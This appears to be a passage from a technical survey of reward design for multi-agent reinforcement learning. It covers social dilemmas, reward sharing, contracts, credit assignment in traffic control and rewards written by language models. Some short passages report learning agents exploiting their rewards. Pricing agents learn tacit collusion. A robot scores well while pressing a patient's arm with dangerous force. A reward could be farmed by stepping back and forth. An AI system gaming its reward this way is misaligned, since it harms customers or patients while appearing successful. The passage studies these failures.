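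Two games, Harvest and Cleanup, have become standard tests. In Harvest, each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back faster when other apples are nearby. The chance that an apple grows back at each step is 5% with at least three apples close by, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 immediately, but the whole group loses the patch. In Cleanup, apples stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river, and agents get no reward for cleaning it. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 reward to fine another agent 50.

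Some games look like social dilemmas but are not, because cooperating is also in each agent's own interest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests a game in which a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run with green ones. When the number of players was not increased gradually during training, agents still ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of green ones arrived many steps later. The agents had a learning problem rather than a conflict of interest, and making them share their rewards slightly lowered the total.

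### How much weight to give the others

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of w in nine games with independent PPO learners. Four of the games show how much the best weight varies. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron by themselves or work together to mine gold, which is worth more. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away.

| Total return | w = 0 | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 3/4 | w = 1 |
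|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, a common reward did much worse than w = 1/2, even though a common reward removes all conflict between the agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. This also fits the earlier finding that agents in this game did badly when their rewards put too much weight on the whole group. Results at w = 1/2 and 3/4 varied widely between runs, so the exact value of w that works best is uncertain.

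Willis and colleagues looked for the smallest weight w that would make seven agents cooperate after they had learned to act selfishly. They first trained the agents on their own rewards, then increased reward sharing in stages. The threshold in their version of Harvest was sharp, with a total return of 295 at w = 1/3 and 540 at w = 0.4. In Clean Up, the agents needed w = 0.5 to cooperate. When the researchers started from agents that had only trained alone, slightly smaller weights also produced cooperation, but more slowly. The weight a designer needs therefore depends on the agents' training history as well as on the game.

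### Rewarding fair outcomes

Hughes and colleagues had tried a different change, based on an economic model of how people react to unequal outcomes. Each of N agents loses reward when it earns less than others and when it earns more:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

They describe α as a simple model of envy and β as one of guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator now gets 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better if β is above 0.4. But an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −5α, compared with 1 for defecting. *Inequity aversion* can therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too.

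Agents in longer games earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a high total reward, with two of them doing most of the cleaning, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent made the harvest sustainable by fining those that took too much, though the group lost a lot of reward to the fines. Delaying the fairness term removed its benefit, which supports their explanation that it works by penalising selfish behaviour immediately, long before the shared resource runs out. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines a fairness term with concern for the others' rewards.

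McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided, which psychologists call its *social value orientation*:

$$u_i = r_i - k\,\big|\theta_i - \arctan(\bar{r}_{-i} / r_i)\big|$$

Here $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the other agents' average reward and $k$ is the strength of the preference. A target angle $\theta_i$ of 0° means the agent should get everything, 45° that it should get as much as the others, and 90° that the others should get everything. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around a mean. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

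| Population | Harvest variant, total | Equality | Cleanup, total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of 45° had almost no effect in Cleanup, probably because agents can meet it by all earning equally little. When every agent had a target of 90°, most did the unrewarded work and a few collected the apples.

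McKee and colleagues attribute the better results in the bottom row to the variety of preferences. However, they did not train a population in which every agent had an angle of 75°, so the change could also come from the mean angle. They did train both kinds of population at a mean of 45°, and variety made little difference. Guo and colleagues later varied a single angle in their own version of Clean Up and got a return of 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. A more moderate angle alone did not help in their version, which is indirect evidence for variety. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), a follow-up, uses varied preferences to produce varied partners, so that agents can learn to play with unfamiliar ones.

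### Rewarding influence over others

Prosocial weights and fairness terms require each agent's reward function to include the other agents' rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used only actions. Agent k receives a bonus for affecting what the others do:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

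The formula compares agent j's action probabilities, given what agent k did, with j's probabilities averaged over every action k might have taken. Suppose k moves or stays still equally often, and j goes left with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays. On average j goes left half the time, so k gets a bonus of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37, whichever action it takes. If j ignored k, the bonus would be 0.

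Groups trained with this bonus earned more total reward in both Cleanup and Harvest than ordinary learners, and more than learners that saw each other's actions but received no bonus. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movements signalled to another agent that there were apples outside that agent's view.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. For example, blocking a doorway changes everyone's actions. The bonus measures how much behaviour changes, not whether anyone benefits. The comparison by Guo and colleagues included neither the influence bonus nor inequity aversion, so their results do not show how either would perform against a well-chosen w.

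### Transfers, payments and contracts

A designer who adds w times another agent's payoff creates extra reward on paper. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, had the agents commit to sharing the rewards they actually receive. Each of n agents keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

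With two agents, this has the same effect as setting w = (1 − s)/s. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting becomes attractive again if each agent keeps more than 60% of its payoff.

Agents that share rewards equally with everyone can give away more than cooperation requires. Suppose three agents stand in a ring. Each gains 1 by defecting, or gives 3 to the next agent by cooperating. If each agent shares equally with both others, it can keep at most 60% of its reward before defecting becomes the better choice. If it shares only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep up to 75%.

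Agents can also learn how to reward each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which each agent has a policy and a separate incentive function that rewards other agents according to what they do. The other agents update their policies using these rewards, and all the agents act in the environment again. Each agent then adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward from the environment minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

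An incentive works only after the recipient has learned from it, and this delay matters. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room game, one agent must lose 1 point of reward by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and receive 10. Ordinary learners had serious trouble with this game even when they had an action for giving rewards, while agents using Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) consistently reached the best outcome. In Cleanup, LIO agents found a nearly optimal division of labour. But the incentives are not deducted from the reward that the giver's policy learns from, so LIO does not show that agents could afford them with real money.

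Payments may also need to change when the game's payoffs change. If all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma doubled, the smallest payment that makes cooperating worthwhile would double too. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses incentives between agents when payoffs change.

A *contract* fixes payments in advance. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets one agent propose a contract that takes effect only if all agents accept it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a defector must pay a cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 2.5, which is more than the 1 for defecting too. Both agents therefore cooperate, so neither has to pay.

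Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a rich enough set of possible contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy, whatever state the game is in, so agents cannot rely on threats they would not carry out. They assume that agents see the full state and that the system enforces contracts automatically. They also show that the proposing agent takes the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could charge a fee of 2 for signing, which would leave it with 5 and its partner with 1, the same as the partner would have had without a contract.

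An outside planner can set the agents' incentives. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor trained a planner to give two learners extra rewards or penalties, based on how these would change the learners' next policy updates. The learners then cooperated in small matrix games where they would otherwise have defected. In some games they kept cooperating after the experimenters switched the planner off, but in others cooperation depended on permanent incentives.

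### Influencing how a partner learns

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the rewards alone and changes the learning rule. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_i$ to raise its return $J_i$ against its partner's current policy. A LOLA agent raises the return it expects after its partner's next learning step:

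$$J_i\big(\theta_i,\ \theta_j + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_j} J_j(\theta_i, \theta_j)\big)$$

The term after $\theta_j$ is the predicted step, with learning rate η. It depends on $\theta_i$, so agent i can choose behaviour that teaches its partner something useful.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better, so an agent has nothing useful to teach the other. In repeated play, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by copying each other's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, so defecting lowers its total discounted reward if the discount factor is above 2/3.

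The table compares what each method would need in the prisoner's dilemma above.

| Method | What makes cooperating worthwhile | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reward transfer | Each agent passes on more than 40% of its payoff | A binding agreement and a common currency |
| Learned payments | A payment of more than 2 for cooperating | Seeing the partner's actions and modelling how it learns |
| Contract | A transfer of more than 2 from a defector to a cooperator | Enforcement and a record of actions |
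| Planner | A bonus or penalty of more than 2 | Authority over both agents, and a budget for bonuses |
| LOLA | The threat of retaliation in later rounds | Repeated play and a model of how the partner learns |

Yang and colleagues point out that LOLA must use the same actions to earn reward and to influence its partner, while LIO has a separate channel for influence. LOLA also predicts the partner's update, whereas LIO measures the result afterwards. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have since extended learning-aware methods to sequential dilemmas.

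### Would a self-interested party agree?

An agent can lose out if it is the only one to adopt a prosocial reward. If only one agent in the prisoner's dilemma has w = 1, it cooperates and its partner defects, so its actual payoff falls from 1 to 0. Willis and colleagues make this objection to rewards that rely on an agent's own goodwill. Someone who controls all the agents can impose the weights, but separate owners have a reason to accept them only if the others are bound too. With a binding agreement to share rewards, each agent gets 3 instead of 1. Without enforcement, each would gain by accepting the share its partner hands over and keeping all of its own reward.

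In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a cooperative agent can do. Their agent estimates its partner's interests by swapping the two agents' roles in its own Q-function, so it doesn't need to see the partner's rewards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an always-cooperative version averaged 0.7 against a selfish PPO learner, which averaged 3.7. Their combined 4.4 was more than double the total for two PPO learners, but the cooperator would have earned more by defecting.

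They then let the agent switch between a cooperative and a hostile policy. The agent adds up how far its partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperative partner. When the sum passes a threshold, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. Against the same kind of learner, this raised the total to 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when the agent was learning both policies at once.

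Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-agent version of Cleanup, probably in part because an agent that disables its partner also loses a cleaner. The total was 14 with two PPO learners, 18 with an always-cooperative partner and 16 with a partner that could switch. These are averages from five runs that varied widely. Morri and colleagues tested only pairs, in which it is always clear who defected. The guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues had no such defence, and needed nearly everyone in the group to share their preferences.

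### What a high total leaves out

Most of these experiments measure success by the sum of the agents' rewards, which can hide large inequalities. In the Harvest variant, McKee and colleagues found that the population with the highest total had the lowest equality. Morri and colleagues found that QMIX, which was trained on the total, achieved a high total in CleanUp-Lite but divided the reward very unequally. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return, and by that measure the varied populations did better in both games. If the designer cares about how the reward is divided, the team score G has to include it.

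Choosing the weights involves a similar judgement. The experimenters in these studies set them, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the highest total reward. This assumes that one unit of reward is worth the same to every agent. If one company's agent counts its profit in cents and another's in euros, the first agent's rewards are a hundred times larger for the same profit, so a shared weight w will favour the first agent's interests.

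The total also covers only the agents in the game. Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high, and their customers pay for it. Calvano et al. (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, each rewarded only for its own profit. Without communicating, the sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price, and typically gained about 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Without being rewarded for cooperation, the sellers had learned the same kind of retaliation that supports cooperation between LOLA agents.

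Later work disputes how far this result applies to real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that the outcome depends on the learning rule. Sellers that updated only the value of the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while sellers that also calculated what other prices would have earned came much closer to competitive prices. But Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing software, and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only when both had adopted it.

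A designer who wants sellers to compete would therefore have to include the customers' losses in G. Raising w would discourage competition, because it rewards each seller for the other's profit.

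## Giving rewards when no agent sees the whole system

A seller's reward can include customers' losses only if someone measures those losses and passes the result to the learner. This may be impossible in a large system. For example, a traffic signal's sensors can count the cars on its own approaches but not the queues across the city.

Each agent's limited view restricts the choice of reward less in "decentralised" systems where the agents train together and only act alone. The reward can then use anything the trainer can measure, including the team score and every agent's own reward. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) allows a city-wide reward because its traffic signals need the reward only during offline training.

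In other systems the agents must also learn without a central trainer, perhaps because they keep learning after deployment. Each agent then has only its own measurements and whatever others send it. A team reward must be sent to every agent, and a difference reward also requires working out, for each agent, what would have happened without it.

### Why a shared reward does not make planning easy

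In a Dec-POMDP, all agents receive the same reward, but each sees only its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that finding the best policies is very hard, even for a planner that knows exactly how the environment works. The proof dates from the early 2000s.

A policy must specify an action for every history of observations. Suppose two agents each receive one of two observations per step and choose between two actions. Over three steps, each agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies per agent and about 268 million joint policies. Over five steps, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ joint policies.

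A single agent with partial observations can summarise its history as a probability for each state and choose the best action for those probabilities. In a team, an agent's best action also depends on what its partner will do, which depends on a history the agent has not seen.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of certain types can cover a grid so that adjacent tiles match. The environment shows each agent one random square, each agent names a tile for it, and the team loses 1 if the two choices break the rules. The agents can always avoid the penalty only if a valid tiling exists. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the environment needs 40 steps to specify both squares, but the agents' policies must be consistent across more than a million squares.

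Bernstein and colleagues show that the decentralised problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. With full observation, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Garrido-Merchán notes that the decentralised problem is undecidable if the task has no time limit, so no algorithm can solve every case.

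These are worst-case results. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of problem. In the simplest, no agent affects another's state or observations and the team reward is a sum of local rewards, so the problem splits into separate single-agent problems. Allowing messages does not reduce the worst-case complexity of any class the paper studies. In practice, designers therefore look for good policies rather than provably best ones, and rely on each agent interacting mostly with a few others.

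### Rewards from nearby agents

A local reward needs no messages between agents, but it leaves out the agent's effects on others. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) tested this with 20 agents in a ring. Each could choose an action that benefited itself and harmed the next two agents. Agents that learned from their own rewards ended with a team return of −159. When each agent's training signal also included its immediate neighbours' rewards, the return was 158. In three other games, where agents bore some of the harm from their own actions, adding neighbours' rewards made little difference.

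Chu and colleagues include other agents' rewards but give less weight to distant ones:

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j \alpha^{d(i,j)}\, r_j$$

Agent i's reward can be a weighted sum of all agents' local rewards, where agent j's has weight α^d(i, j) and d(i, j) is the number of links on the shortest path between i and j. With α = 0 each agent receives only its own local reward, and with α = 1 all agents receive the same city-wide reward. Values in between can make the reward look more local than it is, because a large street grid has 4d junctions at distance d. With α = 0.5, the other junctions together weigh 8 times as much as the agent's own. With α = 0.9 they weigh 360 times as much, although each distant junction counts for little.

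*CityLight* (2024) adds the average reward of directly connected junctions, with an adjustable weight, to each traffic signal's own reward. Without the neighbours' average, a signal can shorten its own queue by releasing cars into a junction that is already full, which may cause gridlock.

In a one-step task, an agent's neighbourhood should cover exactly the rewards that its action affects. Zhao and Li prove that this choice gives the most accurate policy update. Leaving out an affected reward biases the update, and adding an unaffected one makes it noisier without changing its average.

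### Traffic signals on a simulated grid

Drivers care about average travel time, but it makes a poor reward for training traffic signals. According to *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025), a traffic signal cannot observe average travel time when deciding, and nobody can immediately attribute it to one change of lights. Designers therefore use local measures such as queue length and delay.

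Zhao and Li simulated 196 signals on a 28 × 7 grid based on Manhattan. Every ten seconds each signal chose which directions would have a green light, using only its own current phase and the traffic on its own approaches. Its local reward was

$$r_i = 3\,v_i - q_i - 0.3\,w_i - 1.5\,p_i$$

where v is average speed, q is queue length, w is waiting time and p is the difference between traffic flowing in and out, all rescaled to comparable units. Every signal used the same policy network, trained with MAPPO. The experiment changed only whose rewards counted in each signal's update.

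| Rewards that count for each signal | Team return | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1,653 | 6.8 | 298 |
| Also those one link away | 1,664 | 6.7 | 276 |
| Also those two links away | 1,664 | 6.5 | 259 |
| All 196 | 1,068 | 15.6 | 969 |

The signals learned almost nothing from the city-wide reward, and the return stayed close to its starting level. Noise is the likely cause. If all 196 rewards varied independently by the same amount, their sum would vary 14 times as much as one of them, and a signal would need 196 times as many samples to detect the same effect.

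The table does not show which of the smaller neighbourhoods is best, because each figure averages only three runs and waiting times varied between runs by more than the gaps between the first three rows. The good result for local rewards may also depend on the formula, since the inflow and outflow term already makes a signal's reward depend partly on the roads that lead to its neighbours. Signals whose rewards counted only incoming queues might benefit more from adding their neighbours' rewards.

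Chu and colleagues had earlier reported that their method beat independent learners on an artificial grid and in a simulation of Monaco. But the method also gave each signal its neighbours' observations and latest action probabilities, so the improvement may not have come from the reward.

### When distant effects matter

Neighbourhood rewards work well if agents' influence on each other fades with distance. If influence halves with each link, extending the neighbourhood by three links reduces the error from ignoring more distant agents to about an eighth of what it was.

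In an epidemic or a cascading power failure, an agent's influence may not fade with distance. Suppose each infected person recovers with probability 0.2 per step and infects each of four neighbours with probability 0.04. Early in an outbreak, 100 cases become about 80 + 16 = 96 after one step, and the disease eventually dies out. If the infection probability is 0.06, the 100 cases become about 104, and one local decision can eventually affect the whole network. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) found that this kind of growth rate strongly predicts long-range effects. The paper trains agents with a critic that sees the whole network, while each agent still acts on local information. This method outperformed MAPPO at containing epidemics and spreading rumours, but it requires a central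 trainer.

### Tracking whose rewards an action can affect

A fixed neighbourhood also suits moving agents poorly. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, use a *dependence graph*, which records which agents can influence which others' next states and can change at every step. For an action that agent j takes at time t, the training signal is

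$$\sum_i \sum_{k \ge T_{ji}} \gamma^k\, r_{i,\,t+k}$$

where $T_{ji}$ is the number of steps before the action can first affect agent i. Suppose agent 1 can affect agent 2 one step later, and agent 2 can affect agent 3 one step after that. Over three steps the agents receive nine rewards in total. Agent 1's signal uses all three of its own, the last two of agent 2's and the last one of agent 3's. The other three could only add noise.

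Leaving out those rewards causes no bias if the graph is correct. If it is wrong, the bound on the error grows with γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so missing links can cause larger errors in tasks where rewards far in the future matter.

Le and Ta also learn the graph from data. One network predicts agent j's action from j's own state. A second network also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second network's prediction is clearly more certain, the action probably affected agent i, so the algorithm adds a link from j to i.

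Le and Ta tested their learned graphs on level-based foraging, where agents must often combine their strength to collect an item. With IPPO, the typical score was 0.89 with learned graphs, 0.66 with local rewards and 0.68 with global rewards. With MAPPO, the scores were 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77. The learned graphs brought no improvement in SMAClite, a simplified version of StarCraft battles. They note that their method assumes local states reveal the links, and may miss influence that comes from an agent's state rather than its action.

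### Estimating the team's result without a central trainer

Agents that receive a broadcast of the team score can estimate their own effect on it, as in the method of Colby and colleagues. These estimates get noisier as the team grows and become outdated when other agents change their policies.

Without a broadcast, agents can repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours'. Suppose three agents in a line have rewards of 9, 0 and 0. In each round, the middle agent replaces its value with the average of all three. Each end agent keeps two thirds of its own value and adds one third of the middle agent's.

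| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 3 | 1.7 |

All three values approach the team average of 3, though no agent collects all the rewards. Because rewards change at every step, learning agents usually average their critics' parameters instead of the rewards. Averaging parameters makes sense only if the critics have the same structure and inputs, a condition that is hard to meet when agents see different things. The agents are still learning from a team reward, so the credit assignment problem remains.

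| Reward signal | Information needed | Messages while learning | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Own measurements | None | Effects on others |
| Neighbourhood | Nearby agents' rewards | From those agents at every step | Distant effects, or noise if the neighbourhood is too large |
| Dependence graph | All local rewards, and who can affect whom | Usually through a central trainer | Missing or false links |
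| Estimate from a broadcast | Team score and own actions | One number to everyone | Other agents' random actions and changing policies |
| Averaging with neighbours | Own reward and a matching critic | Repeated exchanges | Delay before the estimates agree |

### Messages and traces

Better rewards cannot give an agent the information it needs when it acts. Goldman and Zilberstein show that when agents can communicate directly, exchanging their observations is enough for optimal control. But messages may be slow or use a lot of resources, so agents may have to learn what is worth sending.

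The simplest way to train agents to communicate is to treat messages as extra actions and train them on the team reward. This creates another coordination problem, because sending a message doesn't increase the reward until another agent responds to it, and no agent can learn to respond until the message carries information. In 2016, Foerster and colleagues addressed this by passing the receiver's learning signal back through the message to the sender's network, so the sender learns how a different message would have helped. The agents must be trained together, but they can later communicate without a trainer.

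Agents can also leave traces in the environment, as ants do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) simulated robots that fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel. Each robot left a fading virtual trace of its recent activity, which other robots could sense from nearby. After weighting, the reward was 10 for picking up a pellet, 20 for delivering it, 0.5 for moving closer to the current destination and −0.4 for a collision while unloaded. In the global version, all robots shared the pick-up and delivery rewards.

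| Pellets delivered per episode | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 63 | 73 | 43 | 35 |
| MAPPO | 99 | 57 | 22 | 2 |
| Traces, shared rewards and staged training | 87 | 115 | 105 | 110 |

Even with shared rewards, four robots without traces often jammed the tunnel. Traces prevented this, but five robots could still get stuck. Aina and Ha then trained two robots and added the others one at a time, keeping the earlier policies fixed. In one team of five trained this way, two robots learned to stay out of the tunnel. Shared rewards help make this worthwhile, since a robot that waits would otherwise earn nothing from the deliveries it makes possible.

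Aina and Ha describe the training as fully decentralised, but every robot still has to find out about each delivery to receive its share. Real robots would also need something to store the traces, such as a server or radio tags. The published reward has no penalty for moving away from the destination, so a robot could collect the 0.5 repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

### When agents join, leave or change roles

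An agent's contribution can change when the team's membership changes. In the three-site example, agents 1 and 2 both cover site A, so agent 1's difference reward is 0. If agent 2 leaves, agent 1's difference reward rises to 1, even though agent 1 behaves as before. A critic whose input doesn't show which agents are present would average the two situations.

*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) describes further problems. If an agent leaves before its action leads to a reward, the algorithm may never connect the two. If an agent's equipment wears out, its past results reflect abilities it no longer has. New tasks can also bring penalties that an agent did nothing to cause.

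One study tested Q-learning and MAPPO with three simulated firefighters on a 3 × 3 grid. In some versions, agents dropped out to recharge or make repairs, new fires started, or equipment changed. Each kind of change lowered the average reward, and all of them together lowered it most. Training also took about 1.2 times as long.

Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute these losses to misassigned credit, but they did not measure credit directly. The changes also make the task harder, because a team with one member away will put out fewer fires even if every agent receives perfect credit. The experiment also fixed the maximum team size, and absent agents took no action, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar newcomers.

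If agents can create teammates, the reward also affects how large the team becomes. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) let a team of two simulated predators add members until it had at most ten. Each captured prey was worth 5. In one version every predator received the full 5, so a capture added 10 to the total reward for a team of two and 50 for a team of ten. VDN and MAPPO learned to create the maximum number of predators, even though each new one reduced the team's reward by 50.

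In the other version, the predators split a reward of 5 for each prey caught, and each new predator carried a penalty of 10. Before penalties, two predators that catch 10 prey receive 25 each. If six could catch 20, the total would double to 100, but each would receive only 16.7. Agents that maximise their own return therefore have a reason not to add teammates. VDN, which maximises the total, ended up with about six predators.

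## Using language models and human judgements to write rewards

People wrote most of the reward formulas described so far and adjusted them by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. A designer can instead have a large language model write the reward as program code, or infer a reward from what people do or prefer.

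### A loop of writing, training and revising

Ma and colleagues built a system, also called Eureka, that works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A separate measure of task success scores each policy.
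4. The best candidate goes back to the language model with a record of how its terms and the success score changed during training. The model then writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds and restarts the whole search five times, so one task can require 400 training runs. The search looks for

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that results from training on reward R, and F is the measure of success. For a team, F is the team score G, which the designer still has to define.

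Eureka used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards, which beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Each task had a single learner, even those that used two robot hands.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with later systems, again on robot control. Of 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped, such as giving the language model summarised feedback. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. High scores could also hide bad behaviour. One robot scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

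### The argument that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, start from the surveys' open question of how to choose rewards that make agents adapt to each other. They argue that designing such rewards by hand "is becoming obsolete". They think an instruction such as "collaborate efficiently" keeps meaning that a weighted sum of reward terms loses. They add that a language model can revise the reward as the agents' behaviour changes, and that people can check an objective written in words more easily than a list of weights.

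Most of the evidence Su and colleagues cite comes from outside multi-agent learning. Eureka and a similar system called CARD design rewards for single agents. The other main example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained on problems with checkable answers. Su and colleagues acknowledge that there are few multi-agent demonstrations, and propose five experiments without running any.

The first part of the argument also has a gap, because the agents still learn from numbers and the language model has to turn "collaborate efficiently" into weighted terms, just as an engineer would. Su and colleagues themselves point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. They also describe CARD as using a language model to judge behaviour. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD checks whether a new reward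 ranks earlier successful attempts above failed ones, which requires someone to have defined success.

### A test on teams of two

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) states that nobody had yet extended Eureka to credit assignment among several agents. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) adapted Eureka's procedure to teams and compared it with their own method on three tasks.

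Two of the tasks use Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two chefs earn a reward of 20 for each three-onion soup they deliver. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs. One chef, the supplier, has the onions and dishes and must pass them to the other, the cook, who has the pots. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the chefs share two pots, but each otherwise has a complete kitchen. The third task is level-based foraging, in which two agents must collect each of three items together within 50 steps.

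Every reward trains the same version of MAPPO. Its critic predicts a separate return for each agent, and each agent learns from its own reward:

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\text{task}} + r_i^{\text{shape}}$$

Each chef therefore gets half of the delivery reward plus its own intermediate rewards. If the learner used a single team reward, it would not matter which chef received a bonus.

Urgun and Gungor add a diagnostic module that measures a reward's incentives directly. In Overcooked, it replays a recorded moment twice, once with a chef acting and once with that chef standing still, while the partner stands still both times. Picking up a worthless soup should earn the chef less than standing still, but under the simulator's built-in rewards it earns 5 more.

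In foraging, the module checks whether a reward favours progress towards an item that both agents can reach soon. It measures the distance from each item to the farther agent, then picks the item with the smallest such distance. Suppose agent 1 is 2 steps from item A and 5 from item B, while agent 2 is 8 from A and 5 from B. The farther agent is 8 steps from A and 5 from B, so the module picks B. If agent 1 steps towards A and away from B, the smallest distance rises from 5 to 6. The hand-written reward is based on the distance to the nearest item, so agent 1 gets a reward for that step.

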